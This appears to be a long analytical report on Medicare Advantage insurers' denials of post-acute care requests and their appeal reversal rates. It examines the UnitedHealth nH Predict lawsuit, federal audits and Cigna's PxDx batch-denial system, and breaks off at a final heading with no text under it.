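The table combines its results with average payments per stay in traditional Medicare in 2023, which KFF took from the commission that advises Congress on Medicare payment.

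| Facility | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appealed denials reversed | Average payment per stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | $16,000 |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facility | 54% | 31% | 43% | $24,000 |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | $43,000 |

Healthcare Dive attributed the 95 percent reversal rate largely to UnitedHealth, which reversed 99.7 percent. But the other insurers together reversed about 91 percent, so the pattern is not limited to one company.

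NaviHealth handled half of the nursing facility requests and denied 14 percent of those it handled. Insurers denied 11 percent of the requests they handled themselves, and other contractors denied 9 percent. When patients appealed naviHealth's denials, insurers reversed 97 percent. HHS OIG questioned whether insurers train and supervise their contractors properly. But the 97 percent reversal rate is barely above the rate for all nursing facility denials, so naviHealth stood out more for how often it denied requests than for how often insurers reversed its denials.

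Insurers and their contractors denied 40 percent of requests for skilled care from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11 percent of requests from everyone else. Case mix may explain part of the gap, since a long-term resident's need for skilled care may be harder to distinguish from a need for everyday help. HHS OIG asked CMS to find out why the rates differ.

Insurers differed most on the costlier facilities. Becker's reported that the three largest, UnitedHealth, Humana and CVS, denied between 71 and 80 percent of requests for long-term care hospitals, while the other 16 denied 42 percent. It also reported that Elevance reversed more than 80 percent of its appealed rehabilitation denials and more than half of its appealed long-term care hospital denials, well above the 43 and 36 percent for all insurers combined. UnitedHealth reversed almost every appealed nursing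 facility denial but upheld at least 14 percent of appealed rehabilitation facility denials, since no insurer reversed more than 86 percent of those.

Insurers' groups object that these figures are old. The Better Medicare Alliance (2026), which speaks for the industry, says that plans have since dropped about 6.5 million prior authorizations, including more than 15 percent of those in Medicare Advantage. That reduces the number of requests but is little evidence of how well insurers review the rest, and nearly all members still need approval for a nursing facility. UnitedHealthcare's denials of nursing facility requests had also not become rarer by mid-2024. In a letter to the company, two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) noted that it denied 12.6 percent of these requests in 2022 and 12.9 percent in June 2024. A difference of 0.3 points between a full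 year and a single month is too small to show the increase the senators claimed.

### The denials that outside experts re-read

HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) examined a random sample of the nearly 283,000 denials that 15 of the largest insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. The sample included 250 prior authorization denials and 250 refusals to pay for care that a patient had already received. Investigators removed cases that were not real coverage decisions, such as duplicate claims, and had experts read the remaining files.

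Coding experts compared each denial with the Medicare rule or billing rule that the insurer had cited. If the decision depended on medical need, a physician read the patient's records. If that physician thought the care was necessary, a panel of three physicians had to agree before HHS OIG would count the denial as wrong. If the physician thought the care was unnecessary, the denial normally stood without panel review. This procedure favored insurers, so the error rates are more likely too low than too high.

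| | Prior authorization denials | Payment denials |
|---|---|---|
| Files reviewed | 247 | 183 |
| Request met the rules (95% confidence interval) | 13.3% (8.9–19.3%) | 18.1% (11.7–26.8%) |
| Request met the rules and insurer reversed within three months | 2.8% (1.4–5.7%) | 6.3% (3.0–12.9%) |
| Common causes in the sample | Insurers' own clinical criteria; demands for unnecessary documents | Human error in manual review; faulty claims software |

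Many of the wrong prior authorization denials followed a rule that Medicare does not have. One medical director refused an MRI scan for a 91-year-old with worsening back pain because the patient had not completed six weeks of treatment. Medicare's rule on MRI scans has no such requirement, and the panel thought the scan was necessary. The medical director may have read the file carefully and applied the insurer's rule exactly, so the wrong denial is not evidence that the review was nominal.

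Other cases look more like inattention. One insurer refused Botox for a patient with incontinence for lack of records of earlier use, although the request had included them. A reviewer who had read the whole file would probably have seen them.

Most of the wrong payment denials came from manual processing errors, such as overlooking an approval already on file, or from software programming errors. In one case, a system that should have sent a physical therapy claim to staff instead selected the wrong tax number and denied payment. The insurer said the same fault might have affected 163 other payment requests. The manual errors count against the critics' inference, because an employee can overlook a document only while reviewing the claim.

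HHS OIG could not tell whether CMS would have considered all of these prior authorization denials improper, because CMS allowed insurers to add clinical criteria that did not "contradict" Medicare's rules but had not explained what that meant. Tighter rules took effect in 2024, so the 13 percent may not describe current practice.

### Comparing the sample with the appeals

Patients appealed 7.5 percent of prior authorization denials in 2019, and insurers reversed 82 percent of the denials appealed. If every reversal corrected an error, at least about 6 percent of all denials were wrong. The share reversed in 2018 was almost the same, with 86,193 reversals among 1.5 million denials. The experts' figure of 13.3 percent is about twice this lower bound, and even the bottom of its confidence interval is higher. Treating the 82 percent reversal rate as the insurers' error rate would overestimate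 it about sixfold.

The sample also casts doubt on the assumption that every reversal corrected an error. Insurers reversed about 6 in 100 denials, but the experts found only 2.8 in 100 that were both wrong and reversed. The table below combines the two sources, per 1,000 denials. The first column comes from the sample, the last comes from the program-wide appeal data, and the middle column is the difference between them.

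| Per 1,000 denials, 2019 | Request met Medicare rules | Request did not | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denials | 133 | 867 | 1,000 |
| Appealed | 28 | 47 | 75 |
| Reversed | 28 | 34 | 62 |

On these figures, patients appealed 21 percent of the wrong denials and about 5 percent of the right ones, making them about four times as likely to appeal a wrong denial. Insurers reversed every appealed wrong denial in the sample, but they also seem to have reversed about 70 percent of the appealed denials that the experts would have upheld. Some of those patients may have won with new documents. In other cases the insurer may have conceded, or read the criteria more generously than HHS OIG's physicians did.

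This reconstruction is rough, partly because the 2.8 percent comes from a handful of cases. At the two ends of its confidence interval, the 70 percent becomes 78 or 25 percent, and patients would have been between 1.5 and 20 times as likely to appeal a wrong denial as a right one. The sample also covers one week at 15 insurers and counts only reversals within three months, while the appeal figures cover a year at all insurers.

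Even so, a lower bound that counts every reversal as a corrected error could be too high. If only 28 of every 62 reversals of June 2024 nursing facility denials corrected errors, the lower bound for those denials would be about 8 percent instead of 17. The true share might be much higher, since insurers reverse nursing facility denials more often than denials in general. HHS OIG's 2019 sample was too small to support estimates for separate services, so it cannot settle the question.

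The sample is more informative about the people who did not appeal. Insurers reversed only about a fifth of the wrong denials within three months. HHS OIG projected that, if that week's rate had held all year, the 15 insurers would have wrongly denied about 85,000 requests.

Appeal statistics capture even less of the error in payment denials. In 2018, insurers reversed 258,524 of 56.2 million payment denials on appeal, less than half of one percent. But the experts judged 18 percent of the 2019 payment denials wrong, and insurers had corrected about a third of those within three months. The appeal count is probably low because doctors and hospitals under contract to an insurer use its private dispute process instead of the formal appeal.

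### Do missing documents explain the reversals?

AHIP, the insurers' trade association, argues that the 2026 reports ignore the reasons for denials. According to *OIG MA Report Draws Health Plan Ire, but Expert Wants Transparency* (Connole, 2026), AHIP said that HHS OIG could not separate denials on medical grounds from administrative ones, such as those for missing paperwork or an out-of-network provider. AHIP added that insurers often reverse a denial because the doctor's office has sent information missing from the original request.

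The first point is correct, since the June 2024 data contain no reasons. The second is plausible. If the appeal documents satisfied insurers but not HHS OIG's experts, that would help explain why insurers reversed so many denials that the experts would have upheld. But in Connole's account, AHIP gave no figure for how many reversals happen this way.

The 2019 files contain some evidence against AHIP's claim. In several of the wrong denials, the insurer cited a lack of documentation, but the physicians found enough in the records it already had. One patient with endometrial cancer waited five weeks for a CT scan while the doctor sent more information and appealed. The panel concluded that the original request had been sufficient. If HHS OIG had looked only at the appeal, this reversal would have seemed to support AHIP, because the insurer reversed the denial after receiving new documents.

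Insurers also had time to ask for missing notes. According to KFF, their median response time for urgent Medicare Advantage requests in 2025 was just under 10 hours, and the legal limit was 72 hours. The median includes easy approvals, so denials may well take longer. But an insurer that denies an incomplete request on the first day has chosen not to use the remaining two days to ask the hospital for the missing notes.

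Missing documents are a poor explanation for UnitedHealth's 99.7 percent reversal rate. Nearly every appealed file would have to have lacked essential evidence that, once supplied, showed the patient qualified. Hospitals could raise the rate by appealing only when they have the missing proof, but hardly to that level.

AHIP also pointed to a 2018 HHS OIG audit, which estimated that Medicare had paid rehabilitation facilities $5.7 billion for care that patients did not need. The audit is a reason to examine rehabilitation requests closely, and insurers upheld more than half of the rehabilitation denials that patients appealed. But it does little to explain the nursing facility denials, which insurers themselves reversed in 95 percent of appeals.

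Miranda Yaver, a health policy researcher at the University of Pittsburgh, suggested to Connole that regulators require a recorded explanation for every reversal. The explanation would show whether the denial was wrong from the start, followed a billing code error, or came before a change in the patient's condition.

### Do insurers concede to avoid independent review?

KFF's explanation is that insurers may concede appeals to protect their star ratings. HHS OIG offers the milder explanation that automatic independent review gives insurers a reason to look closely at their denials on the first appeal.

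Evidence from Medicaid managed care supports both explanations. HHS OIG's *High Rates of Prior Authorization Denials by Some Plans* (2023) found that most states don't offer patients in the program an outside medical review of denials. In 2019, insurers reversed about a third of appealed denials in Medicaid managed care, compared with 82 percent in Medicare Advantage. But the two programs serve different patients who need different services, so outside review may explain only part of the gap.

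One exception in KFF's 2025 figures is UnitedHealth, which reversed 81 percent of appealed denials in its Medicaid plans even though they face no automatic independent review. The other large Medicaid insurers reversed between 22 and 48 percent. UnitedHealth's high reversal rate evidently does not depend on the threat of outside review. Kaiser reversed only 40 percent in Medicare Advantage, where independent review is automatic.

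The June 2024 figures fit an explanation based on cost better than one based on independent review. Independent review is automatic for all three kinds of post-acute facility, so it alone cannot explain why the reversal rate is 95 percent for one and 36 percent for another. An insurer deciding whether to concede would weigh the price of the care against the risk of losing. It would concede most readily over a $16,000 nursing facility stay and least readily over a $43,000 stay in a long-term care hospital. The actual reversal rates follow the same order, but they would also do so if insurers made more mistakes about nursing facilities.

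Traditional Medicare is a weaker comparison. Its contractors, who have no star ratings to protect, reversed 28.7 percent of first-level prior authorization appeals in 2022. But they handle a short list of services that the government considers prone to overuse, and their reversal rates ranged from 22.2 percent for hospital outpatient services to 63.9 percent for medical equipment.

If HHS OIG's explanation is right, insurers examine a file more closely once an outsider might see it than when they first denied the care. If KFF's is right, insurers reversed some denials they still thought correct. But an insurer that is sure of its decision has little reason to avoid review by an independent physician, so conceding almost every appeal suggests that insurers doubted the denials.

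### Appeals against ending a stay

Quality Improvement Organizations hear the first appeal when an insurer ends a nursing facility stay. Because these outside bodies decide the case, the insurer cannot concede it, so a high reversal rate there would be much stronger evidence of wrong decisions than the 95 percent rate for refused admissions. Such a rate would also bear more directly on the lawsuits over nH Predict.

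The KFF and HHS OIG figures count requests for approval and exclude these appeals. In their July 2026 letter, the senators asked UnitedHealthcare to report by July 28, for each year since 2023, how many notices ending coverage it had sent to patients in nursing facilities, how long the patients had stayed by then, how many had appealed and what share had won. They also asked how many of the patients who won had received another notice, and how soon. A patient who wins an appeal on Monday and receives a new notice on Thursday counts as a success in the reversal rate but may gain only a few days of care.

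### How CMS responded, and what its own auditors found

HHS OIG recommended that CMS regularly collect data on individual requests, including the type of service and the contractor involved. It also asked CMS to deal with any breakdowns in the first review of nursing facility requests and to find out why insurers' rates vary so much. CMS "did not explicitly concur or nonconcur" with these recommendations. The two recommendations in the HHS OIG report on rehabilitation facilities and long-term care hospitals remain open, and an update is expected on December 7, 2026. CMS is also running a voluntary pilot to collect data by service and plans to make this reporting mandatory from 2027, though KFF expects the results to take several years.

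CMS had been more receptive in 2022, when it accepted all three recommendations that followed the random sample. No one has published a comparable sample of nursing facility denials from 2024. CMS auditors do read some denial files when they check insurers' compliance, and their 2024 audits covered companies with 87.6 percent of Medicare Advantage members, according to CMS's *2024 Part C and Part D Program Audit and Enforcement Report*.

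The auditors concluded that insurers "generally adhered" to Medicare's coverage criteria and had appropriate physicians overseeing denials. They also found that some reviewers had overlooked clinical information that supported approval, and that a software logic error had caused some denials. CMS warned against using these findings to judge insurers' performance. CMS does not calculate the share of denials that were wrong, so the audits cannot update the 13 percent figure.

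A contract dispute reduced the number of audits in 2025. In the remaining audits, auditors again found coverage decisions that did not take all the available information into account, according to CMS's *CY 2025 Part C and Part D Program Audit and Enforcement Report*. CMS advised insurers to give reviewers the complete clinical record to avoid denying necessary care "based only on abbreviated summaries of medical records". CMS did not say whether staff or software had written the summaries.

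## Who decided in the nH Predict cases, the doctors or the software?

Neither the appeal figures nor the federal audits record whether software influenced a denial. A lawsuit may eventually establish whether nH Predict did. Gene Lokken's family and other plaintiffs sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023, seeking to represent every member of its Medicare Advantage plans who was refused benefits because of nH Predict since November 2019. They say the software made the decisions, while UnitedHealth says physicians made every denial. These accounts conflict less than they first appear to, because a physician could have signed every denial while the software still affected how many there were.

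### What nH Predict produces

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), which the company filed with sworn declarations from two naviHealth managers, describes what nH Predict does. The program forecasts a patient's recovery and length of stay, estimates the help the patient will need after discharge, and reports where similar patients went when they left. naviHealth began using it for UnitedHealthcare's members on July 1, 2019, and a UnitedHealth subsidiary bought naviHealth in May 2020.

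None of these outputs is a coverage decision. Medicare pays for a nursing facility stay if the patient needs skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day and, as a practical matter, can get it only as an inpatient there. A 16-day forecast indicates how long similar patients stayed, but whether this patient still needs daily skilled care on day 17 depends on her condition that day.

The difference matters most for patients who recover unusually slowly. In *Barrows v. Humana*, filed in federal court in Kentucky in December 2023, two members of Humana's Medicare Advantage plans made similar allegations about nH Predict. One, JoAnne Barrows, had broken her leg, and her doctor told her to put no weight on it for six weeks. She alleges that Humana stopped paying for her care after about two weeks. A forecast based on patients of similar age and function would be too short for her unless it accounted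 for her doctor's order.

The forecasts could also be too short if the program's database includes stays that insurers ended early, because the program would treat those stays as normal recoveries. Nobody outside the company can check this without the data.

### The plaintiffs' case

According to the *First Amended Class Action Complaint*, the program recommends refusing admission when it predicts that a patient needs no post-acute care, and it sets the date when payment will stop for admitted patients. The plaintiffs do not claim that the program sends out denials by itself, but they say employees are not allowed to depart from its recommendations or dates.

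The most specific evidence for that last claim comes from Casey Ross and Bob Herman, two reporters at the health news site STAT. The complaint cites their November 2023 article for the allegation that UnitedHealth set targets to keep nursing facility stays within 1 percent of the days nH Predict projected, and disciplined or fired employees who deviated. It cites an earlier STAT article for the claim that patients rarely spend more than 14 days in a nursing home before payment denials begin.

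The plaintiffs' own stays fit that pattern fairly well. *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026), by their lawyers Riebel, Asp, Morbey and colleagues, lists ten stays that UnitedHealth stopped covering after 8 to 19 days. Eight of the ten ended within two weeks. In an eleventh denial, UnitedHealth refused one man any post-acute care.

The lawyers argue that such similar stories point to a common cause. But the lawsuit is about shortened stays, so these ten are not a representative sample of UnitedHealth's patients. Many nursing facility stays may also end at around two weeks for ordinary medical reasons. A better test would compare the day each patient's coverage ended with the day nH Predict had forecast. If the two usually match, and the facilities' doctors usually wanted the stay to continue, the forecast was probably guiding the decisions.

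UnitedHealth asked the plaintiffs to identify everything that supported their main allegations. An exhibit to *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) shows that their answers, given in September 2025, listed nearly the same sources each time: STAT's articles, the Senate investigation, a former naviHealth medical director, two former care coordinators, and conversations with more than 150 people who believed that nH Predict had been used to deny their claims. The former employees may be able to testify about how reviewers worked. The list contains no internal data on forecasts or denials, and the plaintiffs said UnitedHealth had not yet given them the documents they needed.

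### The complaint's numbers

The plaintiffs allege that more than 90 percent of denials are reversed, through internal appeals or hearings before administrative law judges, as are more than 80 percent of prior authorization denials. In paragraph 47 of the complaint, they conclude from these rates that nH Predict is inaccurate and that no person meaningfully reviews the denials, an inference that critics of algorithmic denial often make.

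The plaintiffs allege the 90 percent figure "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for something a party believes but cannot yet prove. The figure also leaves out the appeals that matter most in this case, which Quality Improvement Organizations hear when an insurer ends a stay. The 80 percent figure is close to the reversal rate for all Medicare Advantage insurers and services, most of which do not involve nH Predict.

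The complaint goes further in its first paragraph and says the program has a "90% error rate", which treats the reversal rate as a measure of the forecasts' accuracy. Measuring accuracy would require comparing the forecast number of days with the number each patient turned out to need. A forecast could be exactly right and still precede a wrong denial, for instance if a reviewer misread the therapist's notes.

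The plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal. Their source is a KFF study of 2021 claims in the ACA Marketplace, which sells private insurance mostly to people too young for Medicare. Medicare Advantage patients appealed 7.5 percent of prior authorization denials in 2019 and 11.5 percent in 2024, about 40 to 60 times the share in the complaint. Those rates exclude appeals of decisions to end a stay, so the appeal rate for patients in most of the plaintiffs' situations remains unknown.

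Even if the 0.2 percent figure were correct, it would not support the plaintiffs' inference, because so few appeals would provide almost no evidence about the denials nobody contested.

The plaintiffs also allege that UnitedHealth pays claims that reach the last stages of appeal so that no patient gets a final decision to take to court. If that is true, some reversals are attempts to avoid court and aren't evidence of how its reviewers read files.

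### UnitedHealth's sworn account

UnitedHealth has called the allegations unfounded and says that medical directors, not artificial intelligence, make the decisions, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances in* (2025). Its February 2026 filing gives much more detail, including two statements made under penalty of perjury. Allysia Druga, naviHealth's vice president of clinical operations, described how cases move through the company, and Andrea Vogler, a senior medical director who oversees physician training, described the doctors' work.

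About 2,000 nurses and therapists at naviHealth conduct the first review. About 460 handle requests for admission, and 1,500 follow patients who are already in a facility. These reviewers may approve care but not deny it. If they cannot establish that the care is medically necessary, they must refer the case to a medical director. naviHealth has the equivalent of about 122 full-time medical directors.

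The medical director then reads the patient's clinical information and applies Medicare's criteria. New medical directors train for eight to twelve weeks, and specialists in each type of facility teach them the rules. UnitedHealth offered to produce documents showing that medical directors' pay does not depend on how many requests they deny.

According to UnitedHealth's brief, which cites Druga's declaration, only these physicians issue denials on medical grounds, and they don't rely on nH Predict to do so. They have never relied on it to refuse an admission. Other reviewers stopped using it for any part of prior authorization in May 2023. The company uses it mainly to plan for a patient's discharge, for example by arranging home care or ordering safety equipment in advance.

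This account is more specific than UnitedHealth's earlier denial. In February 2025 the trial judge summarized the company's position as denying "any use" of nH Predict. The company may have meant only that it did not use the program to decide coverage, since the 2026 declarations describe regular use for other purposes.

The staffing figures make it plausible that physicians had time to read the files for denied admissions. The June 2024 federal counts imply that naviHealth denied roughly 8,000 nursing facility requests that month, or about 65 for each of its 122 physicians, which is three per working day. But the same physicians also review cases they approve, requests for other kinds of facility and stays already under way, so their full caseload could be several times larger.

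Sworn statements carry more weight than a press release because a false one can lead to prosecution. But these come from managers of the company being sued, and the plaintiffs have not had a chance to test them at trial. Druga can say with some authority what company policy requires. It is harder for any manager to know whether 122 physicians each disregarded a forecast in thousands of cases.

### How a forecast could shape denials that doctors sign

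Even if Druga's sworn account is entirely true, nH Predict could affect how many patients lose coverage because, by that account, it helps set the dates on which naviHealth reviews a stay. On each date, the care coordinator collects the facility's records and either approves more days or refers the case to a medical director. The coordinator has the final say on each date, and some schedule is unavoidable. UnitedHealth points out that Medicare requires facilities to assess patients periodically.

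But coverage can end only when someone reviews the stay, so more frequent reviews create more chances for a mistake. Suppose a patient needs 28 days of care, and each review carries a 5 percent chance of wrongly ending her coverage. With weekly reviews on days 7, 14 and 21, the chance that she loses coverage too early is 14 percent. With a review every three days, she has nine reviews, and the chance rises to 37 percent. The physicians are equally careful in both cases and never look at a forecast.

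A review scheduled just before the forecast discharge date could also lead the coordinator to expect that the patient is nearly ready to leave, and to read an ambiguous therapy note as a sign of that. No published evidence shows how often this happens at naviHealth.

Targets could have a stronger effect than timing. The 1 percent target that STAT reported must be an average over many patients, since 1 percent of a 14-day forecast is only about three and a half hours. A coordinator with 100 patients, each forecast to stay 14 days, could exceed the total by only 14 days. One patient who needed four weeks instead of two would use all 14 days, and every further extension would have to be balanced by another patient leaving earlier than forecast.

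The coordinator can't deny care, but she decides which cases a physician sees. In a hypothetical group of 100 patients whose files leave some doubt, she approves 80 and refers 20 when she has no target, and the medical directors deny 10 of those referred. Under pressure to meet a target, she refers 60. The additional 40 patients have stronger cases for coverage, so the medical directors deny only a quarter of them, but that still doubles total denials from 10 to 20.

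An auditor who looked only at the physicians would see nothing wrong. The physicians would be approving two thirds of the referred cases instead of half, which looks like greater independence. Checking whether a physician read and signed each file would not reveal the cause of the extra denials, because the target affects the coordinators.

The plaintiffs therefore asked for the coordinators' performance measures as well as the physicians'. UnitedHealth objected that coordinators do not deny care, so their targets could not show that medical directors relied on the forecast. The targets could not show reliance, but coordinators choose which patients the medical directors consider for denial, and a target could change that choice.

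A later discipline record would also help show whether the forecast limited how much care coordinators could approve. It effectively did if naviHealth disciplined coordinators when their patients stayed longer than forecast, without asking whether those patients needed the extra days. The allegation would be much weaker if naviHealth disciplined them only for approving stays that failed Medicare's criteria.

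The plaintiffs also allege that after a patient wins an appeal, UnitedHealth immediately requests new records and starts the process again. They say a naviHealth supervisor told one of them, Jackie Martin, to expect further notices ending his coverage. The patient must appeal each new notice within a day or two, so even a patient who wins every time may give up.

### What the admission figures can and cannot be blamed on

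Insurers reversed 97 percent of naviHealth's appealed denials of nursing facility admission in June 2024. If UnitedHealth's account is accurate, naviHealth's reviewers had stopped using nH Predict for admission requests 13 months earlier, so those reversals are not evidence against the program. The data also exclude patients whose stays the program might have shortened.

The May 2023 date comes from UnitedHealth and needs checking against its records. Highmark's guide describes naviHealth staff using nH Predict before admission, either because it describes the older practice or because naviHealth worked differently for different insurers. The change came two months after STAT's first article on the program, and UnitedHealth's brief does not explain why it was made.

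If the date is right, we can roughly compare denials before and after the program was withdrawn. UnitedHealthcare denied almost the same share of nursing facility requests in June 2024 as in 2022, when its reviewers could still use the program for them. Withdrawing it apparently did not reduce denials, which is some evidence that nH Predict was not driving refusals of admission by 2022. The evidence is not strong, because the federal rules had also changed and reviewers may have kept the habits they formed while using the program.

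The October 2024 Senate report found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care requests rose from 8.7 percent in 2019 to 22.7 percent in 2022. Its denial rate for nursing facilities grew about ninefold over the same period. The plaintiffs attribute the rise to naviHealth and nH Predict.

The timing supports them to some extent, since naviHealth took over UnitedHealthcare's reviews in mid-2019. But the contractor and its program arrived together, and hiring a stricter contractor could have led to more denials even if the program had no effect. The 22.7 percent also includes rehabilitation facilities and long-term care hospitals. The rate for nursing facilities was only 12.6 percent, so UnitedHealthcare must have denied requests for the other facilities much more often, and Druga swore that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for those.

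The best evidence on the program's own effect would come from comparing insurers that used naviHealth with and without nH Predict, or requests decided just before and after May 2023. The Senate figures can't separate the two causes because they are yearly totals for one company.

The Senate investigators also described a proposed UnitedHealth tool that would flag cases likely to be appealed. UnitedHealth's lawyers mention it to argue that the investigation was much broader than the lawsuit, and it is not part of the plaintiffs' case. Such a tool could distort reversal rates much more directly than nH Predict could. An insurer could use it to approve patients likely to appeal and deny only those likely to accept the decision. Its reversal and appeal rates would then both look reassuring. The insurer could also put the predictions to good use by rechecking doubtful denials before sending them.

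### Why the case became a contract dispute

The plaintiffs originally brought seven claims under state law, including bad faith and unfair insurance practices. Judge John Tunheim of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed five of them in a *Memorandum Opinion and Order* on February 13, 2025.

UnitedHealth first argued that the plaintiffs could not sue because federal law requires Medicare patients to finish all four levels of appeal before going to court, and none of the plaintiffs had. Judge Tunheim agreed that the rule applied but excused them, partly because patients who had to stop treatment allegedly suffered worse injuries or died, which later payment could not repair. He also reasoned that finishing the appeals would be futile if UnitedHealth answered every successful appeal with a new denial and paid any claim that neared the last stage. At this point in a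 lawsuit, a judge has to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so he did not find that UnitedHealth had done these things.

The harder obstacle was preemption, the rule that federal law displaces state law. Under a law passed by Congress, federal Medicare Advantage standards supersede any state law on these plans except licensing and solvency rules. Judge Tunheim applied the regional federal appeals court's test, under which a state claim fails if it regulates the same subject as a federal Medicare standard or frustrates that standard's purpose.

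The bad faith claim against UnitedHealth failed because it would have required a court to judge whether a denial and the use of nH Predict were reasonable, and federal regulations already govern how Medicare Advantage insurers decide coverage. The claims under Oregon, Minnesota and California statutes failed for the same reason. The plaintiffs also said that UnitedHealth had unfairly kept money it owed for their care, but deciding that would require a court to determine what Medicare covers, which federal law also regulates.

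Two claims survived: breach of contract and breach of the duty to perform a contract in good faith. UnitedHealthcare tells members in its plan documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about their care. A court can ask whether the company kept that promise without deciding what Medicare should cover. In June 2025 Judge Tunheim refused to reconsider his ruling and confirmed that the contract claims cover only breaches of the plan documents.

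The case therefore no longer depends directly on whether the denials were correct. UnitedHealth kept this promise if a physician read the file carefully and wrongly refused care, but broke it if software made the decision, even if the patient did not qualify for the care. A reversal rate is therefore at best indirect evidence that review was missing.

The promise does not specify how long a physician must spend on a file or how free the physician must be to disagree with a forecast. Care coordinators are also clinical services staff, so a denial that was in practice a nurse's decision might satisfy the wording. The plaintiffs say UnitedHealth failed to make "any legitimate individual medical necessity determination". UnitedHealth says the only issue is whether it used nH Predict in place of medical directors. The court has not yet decided whether a nominal review counts as a physician making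 the decision.

### What UnitedHealth must hand over

After that ruling, the two sides argued about evidence for more than a year. UnitedHealth asked to begin with the named plaintiffs' cases, and Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused in September 2025. On March 9, 2026, she ruled on the plaintiffs' requests for documents and gave the company 21 days to comply (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order*, 2026).

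| Subject | UnitedHealth must produce | The judge refused |
|---|---|---|
| Review of claims | Policies, procedures and training for nursing facility claims since January 2017 | Material on rehabilitation facilities and long-term care hospitals; documents on general standards of medical practice |
| nH Predict | Documents discussing or analyzing it; records of its design, approval and use; its developers' names | Its data, rules, source code and underlying medical guidelines |
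| Money | Records of the naviHealth purchase that concern post-acute claims or expected savings on them | The value, revenue and profits of UnitedHealth's businesses |
| Investigations | Records of government inquiries into nH Predict or other AI used for post-acute claims | Internal investigations of other algorithms |
| Employees | Performance, pay and discipline records of post-acute coordinators and medical directors since November 2017 | Disciplinary records of all naviHealth employees |
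| Oversight | The company's AI Review Board's work on nH Predict, and its members' names | None |
| People involved | Contact details of those who decided to end coverage for 300 members; names of staff who taught nH Predict | Contact details for the entire proposed class |

The judge accepted UnitedHealth's evidence that it does not use nH Predict at rehabilitation facilities or long-term care hospitals, because the plaintiffs offered nothing to contradict it. But she did not treat the program's role at nursing facilities as settled. UnitedHealth had objected to naming the developers, saying that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions, and she replied that the parties could argue that point later.

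She also rejected the company's attempt to exclude records from before July 2019, when naviHealth started working for UnitedHealthcare. Those records could show whether denials, training or staff incentives changed when the program arrived. She cited the Senate report's finding that denials had more than doubled.

The employee records are likely to matter most because they should show whether the 1 percent target existed, whom it covered, and whether coordinators faced consequences for missing it. In its filing, UnitedHealth does not deny the target but argues that the coordinators' performance measures are irrelevant and that disciplinary records are sensitive and hard to collect.

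Without the data and code, the plaintiffs will find it harder to test whether the forecasts were accurate or biased toward short stays. They need less information to show that staff followed the forecasts. If patients' records contain both the forecast and the date coverage ended, the plaintiffs could compare the two in a sample of cases.

### Where the case stands

No court has ruled on whether UnitedHealth broke its promise. So far, judges have decided only which claims may proceed and which documents each side must provide. The plaintiffs still need the court's permission to represent other members as a class.

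The latest dispute is over damages. The plaintiffs mainly argue that members paid too much for plans that promised decisions by clinicians but used software to make them. Under this theory, they would have to prove that a plan without the promised review was worth less, but not that any particular denial was wrong. Alternatively, they seek compensation for the harm the alleged breaches caused.

UnitedHealth wants to defend itself with the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from second-guessing prices that a regulator has approved. Medicare Advantage insurers submit their bids to CMS, so the company can argue that a court may not decide members should have paid less. The plaintiffs objected in August 2026 that UnitedHealth had raised this defense too late. On September 1, Magistrate Judge Elkins let the company raise it and moved the deadline for the plaintiffs' expert evidence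 to October 14 (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Scheduling Order*, 2026).

UnitedHealth filed its amended answer on September 4. By mid-October, the docket in Georgetown Law's litigation tracker showed no decision on class status, and its latest entry was another scheduling order, dated September 18.

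## What does Cigna's PxDx system show about denials signed in bulk?

The plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth still have to prove that software influenced its doctors. Less is disputed about PxDx, a system that the insurer Cigna uses on bills for care patients have already received. Cigna agrees that PxDx picks out claims to refuse and that its medical directors then sign off on the denials. The dispute is over whether such a signature counts as a doctor's decision.

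PxDx stands for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Doctors and laboratories bill insurers with codes, one for the procedure and at least one for the diagnosis. Cigna keeps a list of tests and treatments and the diagnoses that qualify each for payment. The system can automatically approve claims whose codes match the list, and it sends the rest to a medical director, who signs denials in batches.

ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, described the system in March 2023. Alan Muney, a former chief medical officer of Cigna who helped develop it, told the reporters Cigna had been paying many small bills because checking them cost more than paying them. Normally a nurse screens a claim and a medical director reviews it, and former executives said processing a denial this way could cost a few hundred dollars.

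Cigna added a test for nerve damage to the list after considering the change in 2014. Its staff estimated that the company would refuse 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid and save about $2.4 million, or about $135 per refused claim. An ordinary denial cost more than that, so refusing the tests would have lost Cigna money if a doctor had had to review each file.

### About 100 hours of doctors' time

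According to internal documents that ProPublica reviewed, Cigna's doctors used PxDx to deny more than 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours, or two and a half weeks' work for one doctor. Reading each patient's file for five minutes would have taken about 25,000 hours, or nearly 80 doctors working full time for the two months.

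A few people signed most of the denials. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, another more than 80,000 and a third more than 63,000. The first rejected about 3,000 claims per working day, which at the average speed would have taken about an hour a day, or 40 hours in total. Federal data imply that naviHealth's medical directors each denied about three nursing facility requests a day.

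An average this low leaves room for very few careful reviews. Even if the doctors had spent no time on the rest, they could have given a full minute to at most 2 percent of the claims, or five minutes to at most 0.4 percent (1,200 of the 300,000).

Cigna has said in court that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate, without giving another. Even if the true average was ten times as long, at 12 seconds, at most one claim in five could have had a full minute of review. A former Cigna doctor described a faster pace than the one in the documents, saying that it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time", or a fifth of a second per claim.

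### What Cigna says the system is for

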